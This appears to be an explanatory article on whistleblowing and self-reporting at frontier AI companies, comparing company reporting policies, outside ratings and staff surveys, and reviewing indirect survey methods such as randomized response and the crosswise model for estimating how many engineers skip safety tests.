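Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. It covers suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards Anthropic requires as its models become more capable. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. Staff can report anonymously through an outside company's software. Anthropic had not published its separate policies for other misconduct. AIWI could not tell exactly how far the policy covers research partners and the extended workforce.

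Google DeepMind has no public policy of its own, though Google's code of conduct sets out reporting channels and prohibits retaliation against employees and the extended workforce. Meta's code refers to a whistleblower policy that outsiders can't read. Meta told the Future of Life Institute in a survey response that it was developing a way for employees to report breaches of its AI safety framework, anonymously if they choose. Those reports would ultimately reach an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, so the recipients would include the people responsible for building and managing the AI.

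xAI gave much weaker assurances when the Future of Life Institute surveyed it in 2025. Its HR department oversaw reports, management had to approve any investigation, and only current employees had protection from retaliation. There was no anonymous reporting. When asked which concerns its policy explicitly covered, xAI selected legal violations and credible safety concerns, among others, but not violations of its own public safety framework. SpaceX has since bought xAI, so these terms may have changed.

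In July 2025, anonymous insiders at xAI leaked documents to Business Insider about a project that asked more than 200 employees to film their faces to train the company's AI. They were worried about consent forms that gave xAI perpetual rights to the recordings. They might have gone to the press in any case, but xAI's policy gave them no way to complain internally without identifying themselves.

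The table shows the five systems. "Probably" means the company scored at least nine out of ten from the Future of Life Institute for the range of people it protects, a measure that includes contractors and former employees.

| | Who receives reports | Anonymous reports | Contractors covered | Former staff covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Managers, HR, Legal, Compliance, security investigators or hotline | Yes | Yes, but often through their own employer first | Only in the EU appendix |
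| Anthropic (safety policy breaches only) | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Google DeepMind | Channels in Google's code of conduct | Unclear | Yes | Probably |
| Meta | Internal channels; senior AI managers under the planned system | Planned for AI safety reports | Probably | Probably |
| xAI (2025 answers) | HR or public authorities | No | No | No |

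None of the five companies regularly publishes how many reports it receives or what happens to them, although Anthropic has informally shared some usage figures in a review with METR. OpenAI's policy offers no leniency to people who report their own breaches. AIWI and the Future of Life Institute do not mention any such leniency at the other four companies.

In all five systems the company itself handles internal reports, which carries a known risk of retaliation. AIWI cites figures from US securities enforcement, not AI, in which 75% of people who won SEC awards had first tried to report internally, while 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had done so. If both figures described the same group, those who reported internally first would have suffered retaliation at about six times the rate of the others. The groups differ, so that number is only illustrative. Part of the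 gap probably exists because employers can't punish people for reports they don't know about.

### How outsiders rate these systems

The Future of Life Institute scores each company from 0 to 10 on 29 measures of whistleblowing policy, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic averages 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. xAI averages 1.0, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral each average 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai both average 0.

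The order of the top three means little. OpenAI gets no points on the index for anonymous two-way reporting, although its policy describes such a system. Full marks on that measure would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6, level with Google's. The institute also gives companies a zero where it has no information, so a low score can result from secrecy or from a bad system. Z.ai, for example, skipped the whistleblowing questions.

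None of the 29 measures concerns self-reports. The closest is a "good faith" standard, which protects people who honestly but mistakenly report a violation that did not happen. All five companies in the table score ten on it. The standard does not protect an engineer who truthfully reports skipping a test from being punished for skipping it. Introducing full immunity for self-reports would not change a company's policy score.

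The institute separately reviews each company's record of treating critics, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, four months before OpenAI dismissed the three researchers. It found no public record of whistleblowing or retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, which is as ambiguous as a low count of reports. The institute also counts having few leaks as good practice, because it takes this as a sign that a company resolves problems internally, but intimidation could also prevent leaks. It also recommends a more direct measure, an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear.

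Listed cases also need careful interpretation because they can include claims that courts dismissed. Google's record includes the case of Victoria Woodall, a sales employee who claimed that the company retaliated after she reported a manager's sexual misconduct. Google denied this, and a judge dismissed all her claims.

AIWI rates transparency separately from quality. A company reaches the first transparency level by publishing its full policy and the second by publishing results, such as the number of reports, the share that are anonymous and how many reporters later left. AIWI does not ask companies to count self-reports separately from bystander reports, so a company could reach the second level without revealing whether people who broke the rules were reporting themselves.

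AIWI called OpenAI's 2026 policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company. OpenAI had wholly or partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations on the earlier version, though it told AIWI that it began the revision before receiving them. The policy requires OpenAI to acknowledge a report within two business days and normally to provide an update within 30 days. But AIWI found no way to appeal and little evidence that Compliance was independent of executives. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that Compliance could investigate senior management without approval. Both accounts may be right, because the power to open an investigation doesn't give Compliance the final decision on punishment. That decision matters most to self-reporters because they have already admitted the facts.

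AIWI campaigns for companies to publish their policies, so it isn't a neutral party. OpenAI discussed the findings with AIWI, while another AI company sent it a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. AIWI's founder declined to name that company to Transformer.

### The companies' case

OpenAI (2026) distinguished between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets when it published the revised policy. It argued that its technology affects US national security and said that confidentiality agreements still bind current and former employees, except where the law protects a disclosure. Transformer considers it reasonable for executives to fear that staff might release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing.

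The security argument has grown stronger as models have improved. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks for them. An employee who published such results to prove that a company had neglected safety could help criminals exploit the flaws. This risk justifies controlling who receives the technical details, but not stopping former employees from saying that a launch was rushed. OpenAI was able to drop its general non-disparagement clauses while keeping its confidentiality rules.

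Companies can also defend their power to discipline people who report themselves. OpenAI's definition of misconduct ranges from skipped safety procedures to theft, harassment and bribery, and few people would want an employee to escape punishment for harassment by being the first to report it. If an engineer keeps skipping tests, the company may also need to take him off release work, even if he admits it openly. Colleagues who delayed their own launches to run the tests might resent him keeping his job and bonus.

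These are good arguments against a blanket amnesty, but they don't rule out a narrower promise. A company could guarantee that nobody will lose their job for a first skipped test if they report it promptly and fully. The guarantee could exclude theft and harassment, and the company could keep the right to reassign people. It would still have to decide what counts as prompt and full, and staff would have to trust it to decide fairly.

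OpenAI's misconduct category for AI safety policies excludes unintentional violations, but that is no substitute for promising leniency to staff who report themselves. The exclusion protects an engineer who forgot a test whether he reports the lapse or an auditor finds it, so it gives him little extra reason to come forward.

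## Surveys of AI company staff and studies of past whistleblowers

A reporting policy helps staff only if they know about it and trust it. In 2026, AIWI invited employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI to take a survey on speaking up. It developed the questions with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved them. AIWI has promised a report but does not appear to have published one, so the number of respondents and their answers remain unknown.

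### How the survey works

The survey has a five-minute core and a ten-minute extension. The questions cover which concerns staff could raise, what stops them, how people evaluate concerns, and which channels they could use. Respondents can skip any question, including the one about where they work. AIWI invites "any employee" of the six companies but doesn't mention contractors or former staff, who often have weaker protection.

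To keep answers anonymous, the group says it uses no cookies and does not track IP addresses. It asks people to use a personal device and a private network. If people leave contact details, the group stores them separately from their answers.

The group also has to keep out people who don't work at these companies. A work email address would prove that someone does, but it would also identify them, so the group relies partly on how it recruits people and asks trivial questions that only an insider should be able to answer. It also looks for odd patterns in how people move through the survey and removes responses that contradict themselves.

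These checks may exclude an employee who changes a few details to avoid recognition and so gives contradictory answers. A manager who wants to make the company look good, however, would pass the insider questions easily. The group tries to discourage such flattering answers by promising not to rank companies. The privacy promises are also inconsistent, since AIWI advertises "no metadata collection" but says elsewhere that it monitors metadata on survey completion. AIWI may mean only that it records how people fill in the form, not where they connect from, but a nervous employee might close the page without working that out.

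### Results from an earlier survey

AIWI had already run a similar survey. Its founder, Karl Koch, described interim results in August 2025 in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, whose host has donated to AIWI. Koch said that 55% of respondents were unaware of a whistleblowing policy that their company claimed to have. More than 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers. About half had little confidence in their ability to judge risks, and none were confident that the government would understand or act on a report.

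Koch did not say how many people answered. If 20 did, the 55% would be 11 people, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. AIWI sent links through its own contacts and later added a public call for responses, so this sample wasn't random.

If the 55% figure is roughly right, it limits what leniency could achieve. In the invented example from the first section, leniency raised the share of participants who report from 5% to 40%. If 55% of them had never heard of the offer, the share would rise only to about 21%.

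Finding out about a reporting policy can also feel risky. An insider quoted in *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* felt uncomfortable asking directly about the company's procedures. Someone who has just broken a rule has more reason to be uncomfortable, because a sudden interest in the policy might make a manager curious.

### Who answers and who doesn't

The most frightened employees may not answer a survey about fear. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 employees are afraid to report violations, and 5% of them respond, along with 20% of everyone else. Only 15 of the 155 responses would come from frightened employees, so about 10% of staff would appear to be afraid when the true figure is 30%.

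Anger can distort the results in the other direction. If 100 of the 1,000 employees have a grievance against the company, and half of them respond compared with 10% of their colleagues, aggrieved employees will make up 36% of respondents but only 10% of staff. Both distortions could affect the same survey, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

Researchers can sometimes correct for this if they know whom they invited and how those who answered differ from those who didn't. An open call makes that difficult because nobody knows how many people saw it. Response rates can be low even with a list of invitees. A 2024 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts received answers from 1,489 people, about a tenth of those contacted, according to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

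### Nobody appears to have asked about staff's own violations

No published study appears to have asked AI company staff whether they have broken safety rules themselves, and AIWI's listed topics do not include this question. Employees can more easily give an honest answer about what would stop them from reporting, because they can name fear of dismissal without admitting that they have anything to report. But researchers can't tell from that answer whether an employee fears punishment for their own violation or retaliation for reporting someone else's.

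A survey could separate the fear of self-incrimination from other fears about reporting without asking anyone to confess. Researchers could ask a random half of respondents to imagine seeing a colleague skip a safety test, and the other half to imagine having skipped it themselves. If 60% of the first group and 25% of the second said they would report it, the difference of 35 percentage points would be a rough estimate of how much people's own involvement deters them from reporting. People tend to overestimate their own courage, and shame could account for some of the difference. The experiment also wouldn't show how many people had actually skipped tests. Estimating that would require indirect questioning, which conceals each person's answer.

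Other research on AI staff has mostly collected opinions. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers about their attitudes to the technology. The nonprofit Palisade Research filmed interviews with 22 current and former staff of AI companies and had published 12 when Smartmania covered the series. Palisade acknowledges that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that safety teams are over-represented. People who agree to discuss their employer on camera are also unlikely to be the most frightened.

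There is more evidence of silence about safety concerns in general. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a study that found AI workers keeping concerns to themselves for fear of damaging their reputations. In 2024, employees of leading AI companies spoke privately to the consultancy Gladstone AI for a report commissioned by the US State Department. Many thought they would lose their influence over future decisions if they went public, according to *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024). Fear of losing influence can silence someone who has done nothing wrong and isn't worried about losing their job.

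One expert with direct knowledge of an AI company told Gladstone that the company was gaming its safety evaluations. Because Gladstone protected its sources, readers can't tell whether the expert was an onlooker accusing others or had worked on the tests and was partly confessing.

Surveys in ordinary workplaces show that some people will admit to breaking rules about AI. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* describes a survey in which employees said they used AI tools that their employers prohibited, and 40% of these employees said they were doing "whatever it takes" to complete their work. But using a banned chatbot to finish a presentation is much easier to admit than skipping a test for dangerous capabilities.

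### What 30 whistleblowers can show

Studies of real whistleblowers examine what people did rather than what they imagine they would do. Beri and Baker took their 30 cases from lists compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US group that works with whistleblowers. They spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, mainly reading interviews and news reports. At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, and about four-fifths of those were mid-level employees or executives.

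Where the table gives a range, the upper figure includes every unclear case.

| | Share of the 30 whistleblowers |
|---|---|
| Feared retaliation | 43–83% |
| Doubted that anyone would act on the report | 40–83% |
| Feared social consequences | 47–77% |
| Feared legal consequences | 17–60% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered damage to their career | 43–57% |
| Saw little or no effect on their career | 23–40% |
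| Benefited in their career | 17–30% |

The ranges for fear are wide because it is hard to establish, years later, what worried people who spoke up anyway. Still, people doubted that a report would achieve anything about as often as they feared retaliation. An engineer who expects the company to ignore a confession has little reason to make one, even if promised leniency.

The whistleblowers also became more likely to report outside their organisations over time. Half made their first report internally, but at least 83% made their last one to an outside party.

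Beri and Baker put the share of complicit whistleblowers in their sample at 20–33%, but they don't compare how much complicit and innocent whistleblowers feared prosecution or how much their careers suffered. The sample would be too small for a reliable comparison anyway.

### Why the silent stay out of sight

Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample leaves out people who stayed silent and people whose reports achieved nothing. They collected information about colleagues who had stayed silent, but found it too sparse and imprecise to publish.

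Without data on colleagues who knew but stayed silent, the sample can't show how much complicity deters people. Suppose a quarter of whistleblowers took part in the wrongdoing and the rest were bystanders. If equal numbers of participants and bystanders knew about it, participants were a third as likely as bystanders to speak up. If three times as many participants as bystanders knew, they were a ninth as likely. If three times as many bystanders as participants knew, both groups were equally likely to speak up.

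Even if we knew the ratio of participants to bystanders, we wouldn't know how many people stayed silent. If participants were a third as likely to report as bystanders, the reporting rates could be 10% and 30%, or 1% and 3%. A sample of 30 whistleblowers would look the same in both cases, even though almost everyone kept quiet in the second.

### AIWI's named and anonymous cases

AIWI's *Case Studies* describes a search that found more than 70 whistleblowing cases related to AI safety or major technology companies. AIWI has published 22 of them so far, six with named whistleblowers and sixteen with anonymous sources. It did not ask the companies to confirm the accounts.

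The named cases are Daniel Kokotajlo at OpenAI, Timnit Gebru and Jack Poulson at Google, Shane Jones at Microsoft, Frances Haugen at Facebook and Lukasz Krupski at Tesla. They vary widely. For example, Haugen's disclosures were about harm from social media, and Krupski's were about the safety of Tesla's cars.

Their later careers also differed. Three of the six founded organisations that work on AI accountability, while Jones still works at Microsoft. Krupski won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation but remains unemployed, according to AIWI. Kokotajlo risked equity worth about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth.

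AIWI wrote in its newsletter that the six whistleblowers had tried internal channels first. Its individual case studies show this for only four, and list Haugen and Kokotajlo as having gone outside the company. AIWI also reports that all six cases had some effect on the company, but a search for known whistleblowers is likely to miss people whose reports changed nothing.

The sixteen anonymous cases date from March 2025 to February 2026. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* says these disclosures outnumbered all the named cases AIWI had documented over nearly a decade. The published totals support this claim, but they aren't good evidence that anonymous reporting is growing, because AIWI chose which cases to publish and tracked anonymous ones for only a year.

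The number of cases also differs from the number of people who came forward, because each case is a news story or a group of related stories. One relied on a single source at OpenAI, and another on more than 30 current and former xAI workers who described users' requests for child sexual abuse material. Some sources did not work for AI companies. They included a former Pentagon official, in a story about xAI's military contract, and US federal employees, who helped describe how the government was using xAI's chatbot. The count by company is also uncertain. AIWI attributes six cases to OpenAI and five to xAI, but its own list contains seven for OpenAI and six for xAI.

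In one of the OpenAI cases, the company's security team reportedly fed news articles to a custom version of ChatGPT that had access to internal messages and documents. It compared the articles with the internal material to identify employees who had access to the leaked information. Researchers who publish survey comments word for word could expose respondents to the same technique. Koch gave respondents some protection by paraphrasing the comments he read out on The Cognitive Revolution.

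AIWI often gives the anonymous sources' jobs but does not systematically record whether they took part in what they described. Eight people told the Financial Times that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, and one of them had tested its o3 model. That person may have been describing their own rushed work, but the company had set the schedule. Anonymous engineers were among the sources for reports that Meta had submitted a specially optimised model to public benchmarks instead of the version it released. If any of them had helped prepare that model, their accounts were partly self-reports, but they appear in the count as ordinary leaks.

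## Asking researchers about their own misconduct

Indirect questioning, which conceals each person's answer, has mostly been used outside AI companies. Surveys about research misconduct are a close parallel, because they ask skilled professionals to admit to things that could end their careers and that often nobody else knows about. But the whole scientific profession condemns inventing data, whereas an engineer who skips a safety test may have broken only a company rule.

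Few people admit to the worst offences when researchers ask them directly. *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?*, a review and survey of questionable research practices, reports that slightly under 2% of respondents to a survey by Martinson and colleagues admitted outright misconduct. In the same survey, 33% admitted at least one of ten lesser breaches in the previous three years. Two later surveys tried to get more honest answers, one by rewarding people for telling the truth and the other by making each person's answer ambiguous.

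### Paying psychologists to be honest

Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2012) emailed an anonymous survey to 5,964 psychologists at major US universities. They received 2,155 responses (36%), though a third of the respondents did not finish. They asked the psychologists whether they had ever engaged in each of ten practices, ranging from leaving some measurements out of a paper to falsifying data.

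The researchers told a control group that they would donate to charity for each respondent. They told everyone else that the size of the donation would depend on how truthful the respondent was, as judged by the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring method that Prelec invented.

The method can reward honesty even though nobody knows who is honest. Respondents answer a question and also predict how others will answer it. An answer earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. The main part of the score is

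log(actual share giving the answer ÷ predicted share).

Suppose respondents predict that 10% will admit to hiding a failed study, and 15% do. "Yes" then scores log(15/10), or about 0.41, and "no" scores log(85/90), or about −0.06. Respondents don't know these shares in advance, but people who have hidden a study tend to take their own behaviour as a sign that others do it too. They therefore expect "yes" to be more common than most people predict, and so to score higher than "no". People who have never hidden a study expect the opposite. The argument depends on people reasoning this way and expecting others to answer honestly.

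The researchers gave the psychologists a link to the original article but did not explain the formula, and probably few of them worked through it. The method therefore depended on the psychologists believing that a lie would cost their charity money.

The table shows five of the ten practices.

| Practice | Admitted, control group | Admitted, truth-serum group | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
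| Left some measured outcomes out of a paper | 63.4% | 66.5% | 78% |
| Reported only the studies that "worked" | 45.8% | 50.0% | 67% |
| Presented an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% | 54% |
| Stopped collecting data early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% | 36% |
| Falsified data | 0.6% | 1.7% | 9% |

Admissions of falsifying data nearly tripled, but they came from a few dozen people at most, and the difference could be due to chance. Only two of the ten differences, those for stopping data collection early and for presenting an unexpected finding as predicted, passed the strict threshold the researchers set to account for making ten comparisons. Across the nine practices other than falsification, the average admission rate rose from 33.0% to 36.6%. The researchers could not tell how much of the rise came from the reward and how much from the accompanying request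 to be truthful.

The combined estimate is less reliable than the admission rates because it relies partly on guesses. The researchers asked respondents to guess what share of other psychologists had engaged in each practice, and what share of those would admit it. Dividing the admission rate by the second guess gives another estimate of prevalence. If 2% of people admit to falsifying data, and respondents think that only one falsifier in ten would admit it, the implied prevalence is 20%. The combined estimate is the geometric mean of the admission rate, the first guess and this implied prevalence.

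For falsification, the admission rate was 1.7% and the combined estimate was 9%, so the other two figures must average about 20%. The combined estimate therefore depends heavily on psychologists' beliefs about one another, which could come from direct observation or from gossip about a few notorious cases. John and colleagues thought the combined figures were probably conservative, since some people will have denied things they did. Readers can also mistake these estimates for admissions. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) reports that 54% of psychologists admitted to presenting unexpected findings as predictions, when at most 35% did.

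Another objection is that some of the practices can be innocent. A psychologist might reasonably leave out a measurement that gave the same result as another one. People who admitted a practice usually defended it, rating it 1.70 on average on a scale from 0 (indefensible) to 2 (defensible). When the researchers later asked a smaller group to rate the practices, whether or not they had done them, the average in every branch of psychology was below 0.75. An engineer who believes that skipping a test was justified might therefore honestly deny breaking any safety rules. It would be better to ask whether the engineer had released a model without running the test.

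The answer options also affect how much people admit. John and colleagues asked 133 people at a conference about 25 practices. Those who could answer only yes or no admitted to an average of 3.8 practices, while those who could choose between "never", "once or twice", "occasionally" and "frequently" admitted to 6.0. Some people who had done something once or twice apparently answered "no" when they had only two options. Offering four options raised admissions by about 60%, compared with 11% for the truth serum, though the two studies used different people and practices.

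Later surveys also produced very different figures. Fiedler and Schwarz used different question wording and a different definition of prevalence, and found that less than 10% of German psychologists didn't report every outcome they had measured. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the original survey in Italy and found 48%. A company that changed its survey questions from one year to the next could easily mistake the effect of the wording for a change in behaviour.

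### How randomized response works

The truth serum gives people a reason to be honest but does not make honesty safer. Randomized response, which Warner proposed in 1965, protects people by making some of their answers random. In the forced-response version, a die or another random device sometimes determines their answer.

Suppose an AI company wants to know how many of its 300 engineers skipped a required safety test in the past year. Each engineer rolls a die in private and follows these instructions:

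1. If the die shows one, answer "yes", whatever the truth.
2. If it shows six, answer "no", whatever the truth.
3. If it shows any other number, answer truthfully.

A "yes" might be a confession or might only mean that the engineer rolled a one. The company can still estimate the total. On average, 50 engineers will roll a one and 50 will roll a six, leaving 200 who answer truthfully. If 75 people say "yes", about 50 of them did so because of the die. The other 25 are confessions from the 200 truthful engineers, which is 12.5%. In general,

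share answering "yes" = 1/6 + (2/3) × prevalence,

so

prevalence = (share answering "yes" − 1/6) ÷ (2/3).

The die makes the estimate less precise. With 300 respondents, the standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically differs from the true value by chance, is about 3.8 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for a direct question that everyone answered honestly. The company could therefore say only that between about 5% and 20% of its engineers had skipped the test. With 50 respondents, the standard error is about 9 points and the range is zero to about 31%, too wide to be useful for a single team.

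In practice, some people answer direct questions dishonestly. If half the engineers who skipped the test denied it, a direct question would give an average estimate of about 6%. With 300 respondents, its typical error from bias and chance combined would be 6.4 points, which is larger than the error with the die. With 50 respondents, its typical error would rise to 7.1 points, but the error with the die would be larger still.

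The die also gives only partial protection. Engineers who skipped the test say "yes" five-sixths of the time, while others say it one-sixth of the time. If a manager saw one engineer's "yes", the chance that this engineer had skipped the test would rise from 12.5% to about 42%. That could be enough to make the manager look through the engineer's work, though it would not be proof. More randomness would protect engineers better. If only half of them answered truthfully and the rest were split evenly between a forced "yes" and a forced "no", the chance after a "yes" would be 30%, but the standard error with 300 respondents would grow to 5.4 points. The company would still need to keep answers separate from names.

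The method also requires innocent people to say "yes" when they roll a one, and some may refuse. If ten of the 50 engineers who rolled a one answered "no", the estimate would fall from 12.5% to 7.5%.

### The Dutch national survey

*Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of academic researchers across the Netherlands. The survey used randomized response to ask about fabrication (making up data or results) and falsification (manipulating research materials, data or results). Because the technique takes longer than a direct question, the survey asked about 11 less serious practices directly. All the questions covered the previous three years.

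The researchers hired a market research company to send the invitations, so they never handled respondents' email addresses. The company did not store IP addresses and handed over the anonymised answers only after the researchers had published their analysis plan.

The survey estimated that 4.3% of researchers had committed fabrication and 4.2% falsification, each with a margin of about 1.4 points. An estimated 8.3% had done at least one. Earlier surveys had generally found 2–3%. Randomized response may have drawn out more confessions, but the Dutch survey had no comparison group that was asked the same questions directly. Differences in country, year and definitions could also explain the higher figure.

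The three Dutch figures suggest that oddly few researchers both made up and manipulated data. The rates for the two offences add up to 8.5%, and 8.3% of researchers did at least one. If researchers who make up data also tend to manipulate it, the overlap should be much larger. An overlap this small is roughly what would happen if the two offences were unrelated, or if some people had answered at random. The margin of error on the 8.3% figure is about two percentage points, so this is only a hint.

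Even a survey this large gave imprecise results for smaller groups. The estimate for fabrication in the arts and humanities was 0.7%, with a range from zero to 5.1%.

The low response rate is a bigger problem. Only eight of the 22 institutions supported the survey, and about 21% of their researchers responded. For the other 14, the email addresses came from public sources such as university websites, and Gopalakrishna and colleagues could not calculate a reliable response rate. In all, 63,778 emails led to 6,813 completed surveys.

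Randomized response protects people who answer a survey, but it doesn't correct for those who ignore the invitation. If people who had fabricated data were half as likely to take part as their colleagues, the true rate would be about 8%, not 4.3%. Gopalakrishna and colleagues could not check how well their sample represented Dutch researchers, but they trust the results because the main findings agree with those of other surveys. This agreement is weaker evidence if guilty researchers avoid those surveys too.

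Researchers who thought that reviewers were likely to notice questionable practices were less likely to report misconduct of their own. The odds of reporting it fell by nearly 40% for each standard deviation increase in this belief. The belief may have deterred misconduct, or it may have made researchers more nervous about admitting it. Results from a survey of AI company staff would be ambiguous in the same way, because a team that expected audits might break fewer rules or admit to fewer violations.

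### List experiments and the crosswise model

In a list experiment, which doesn't need a die, researchers randomly assign people to see either a list of harmless statements or the same list plus a sensitive one (*Hidden Topics*, 2026). People say how many of the statements are true of them, but not which ones.

For example, half of a company's engineers might see four statements such as "I worked on a weekend last month" and "I have changed teams". The other half would also see "I released a model without running a required test". If the first group said that an average of 2.000 statements were true of them and the second group said 2.125, the extra 0.125 would imply that 12.5% had skipped a required test.

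This method works only if people count honestly and the sensitive statement does not change how they answer the harmless ones. It also fails to protect anyone to whom all five statements apply, because answering "five" reveals that the sensitive one is true. The researchers should therefore choose harmless statements that are unlikely to all be true of the same person.

In the crosswise model, people answer two yes-or-no questions at once. One is sensitive and the other is harmless, such as whether their mother was born in January or February. They report only whether their two answers are the same or different. Because a "same" could mean two yeses or two noes, neither response is an obvious confession. If one-sixth of mothers were born in those two months, then

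share answering "same" = 5/6 − (2/3) × prevalence.

If 75% say "same", the prevalence is again 12.5%. This method is as precise as the die method, but no respondent is told to give a false answer.

The table compares the methods when the true prevalence is 12.5%. The list experiment figures assume two equally sized groups whose counts have a standard deviation of one.

| Method | What the respondent reports | Standard error, 300 people | Standard error, 50 people |
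|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question, answered honestly | Yes or no | 1.9 points | 4.7 points |
| Randomized response with a die | Yes or no, sometimes forced | 3.8 points | 9.2 points |
| Crosswise model | Same or different | 3.8 points | 9.2 points |
| List experiment | A number | 11.5 points | 28 points |

The list experiment would need around 2,800 respondents to match the precision of the die method with 300. Few AI companies could recruit that many from their technical staff.

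*Estimating the prevalence of researcher misconduct* describes a study with this problem. UK academics in the biological sciences answered questions about five kinds of misconduct through a list experiment, the crosswise model and direct questions. Only about half of the 187 participants completed each part. On the assumptions in the table, a list experiment with about 100 people has a standard error of 20 percentage points, which is far too large to detect misconduct that a few percent of scientists commit.

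### When more admissions are not more truth

Researchers usually judge these methods by whether they produce more admissions than a direct question. They assume that people may hide something shameful but would hardly invent it, so a higher figure must be closer to the truth. The crosswise model does well by this test. Schnell and Thomas, in *A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model*, combined results for 141 questions and found that the model's estimates averaged 4.9 points higher than those from direct questions.

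But people can also confess by mistake. Höglinger and Diekmann (2017) tested this in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research* with questions to which almost everyone should answer "no". They asked members of a German online panel whether they had ever received a donated organ or had Chagas disease, which is very rare in Germany. When they asked directly, none of 548 people reported a transplant and two of 547 reported the disease. Estimates from the crosswise model were 8% and 5%.

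Careless answers could produce errors of this size. People who pick "same" or "different" at random affect the estimate, on average, as if half of them were guilty. If nobody had broken a rule and 10% of people answered at random, the crosswise model would give an estimated prevalence of 5%. Höglinger and Diekmann found no single cause, but suspected that some people had rushed through the instructions and that some birthday questions had not worked as expected.

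Schnell and Thomas found an average gain of 4.9 points, which is about as large as these errors. The studies covered many groups and questions, so this doesn't prove that mistakes caused the gain, but the gain alone is poor evidence of honesty.

Comparing people's answers with what they did is more informative. Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, gave online workers a chance to cheat for a two-dollar bonus and then asked whether they had cheated. They randomly assigned the workers to different games and ways of asking, and analysed 6,152 of them.

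In one game, players privately predicted the roll of a die, rolled it on screen and reported whether they had been right. Honest players would win one time in six, so any wins above that rate had to come from cheating. About 25% of players cheated. Only 10% of the cheaters admitted it when asked directly, and forced-response questions did no better. The crosswise model raised the admission rate to almost 30%, but it also wrongly counted about 11% of honest players as cheaters.

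The crosswise model put the overall cheating rate at about 15%, which was closer to the truth than the other methods' estimates of under 5%. But only about 7 of those 15 percentage points came from cheats. The other 8 came from honest players, so more than half of the apparent confessions were false. If a company used such estimates to compare teams, the differences might mostly reflect how many people on each team had misread the instructions.

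In a second game, players won by rolling a six, and they could see that the computer might be recording the rolls. Only about 5% cheated, and about 70% of those admitted it when asked directly. The indirect methods did no better, and the forced-response method gave a slightly negative estimate of cheating, which can happen only by chance or if people refuse to give the forced "yes". Höglinger and Jann suggest that a guarantee of privacy can also make lying safer. Someone who expects the researchers to check the facts may admit cheating when asked directly but deny it when a random device hides their answer.

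These players risked embarrassment over two dollars rather than their careers, so the experiment may understate how much an engineer would value the protection. Indirect methods have also done better in other studies. Höglinger and Jann cite an older meta-analysis, mostly of face-to-face and paper surveys, which found that randomized response was more accurate than direct questions on average, though the results varied widely. In an experiment that induced participants to cheat, Hoffmann and colleagues (2015) found that the crosswise model recovered the known rate of cheating, while a direct question gave a much lower one. But a total can be correct only because individual errors cancel out, as happened when Höglinger and Diekmann asked about a school qualification and checked the answers against what the same people had said before.

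Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch (2022), in *More than random responding*, defend the crosswise model and an extended version of it against the charge that random answers explain its results. In an earlier paper, *Can detailed instructions and comprehension checks increase the validity of crosswise model estimates?* (2020), they examined whether false confessions came from people who misunderstood the instructions. A company could use detailed instructions and comprehension checks, then see whether they worked by asking staff if they had skipped a test that never existed. If the estimate for the imaginary test was 6%, an estimate of 8% for a real one would be weak evidence that staff had skipped it.

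False confessions are a less serious problem for John and colleagues' survey of psychologists. They too assumed that higher figures were more accurate, but they asked simple, direct questions, which are less likely to confuse people. The ambiguity of the practices and the guesses behind the combined estimates are better reasons to doubt their results. The Dutch survey is more vulnerable to false confessions because the researchers used a more complicated technique and included no question to which the true answer was known to be "no".

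These indirect methods all rely on respondents to follow unusual instructions. Garbling, which researchers have tested in a factory, instead has the recipient of a report alter some of the answers after people give them.

### Surveys of machine-learning researchers

Machine-learning researchers can make results look better than they are by letting test questions leak into a model's training data, comparing a new model with a deliberately weak rival, or running an experiment many times and reporting the best attempt. Some of these methods resemble what an AI company employee might do to get a model through a safety test.

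*Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* argued in 2021 that researchers could easily repeat John and colleagues' survey in machine learning. No published study appears to have done so, with or without the truth serum, but a few surveys have been similar.

*GhostCite* (2026) looked for invalid citations in published papers and surveyed active researchers about how they check their references. The survey was anonymous, asked direct questions, and included two contradictory statements, one about often copying references without checking them and one about meticulously verifying every detail. Three of the 97 respondents agreed with both, and the researchers excluded them. This catches some careless answers, but not respondents who lie consistently. Copying a reference without checking it is also much easier to admit than inventing a result.

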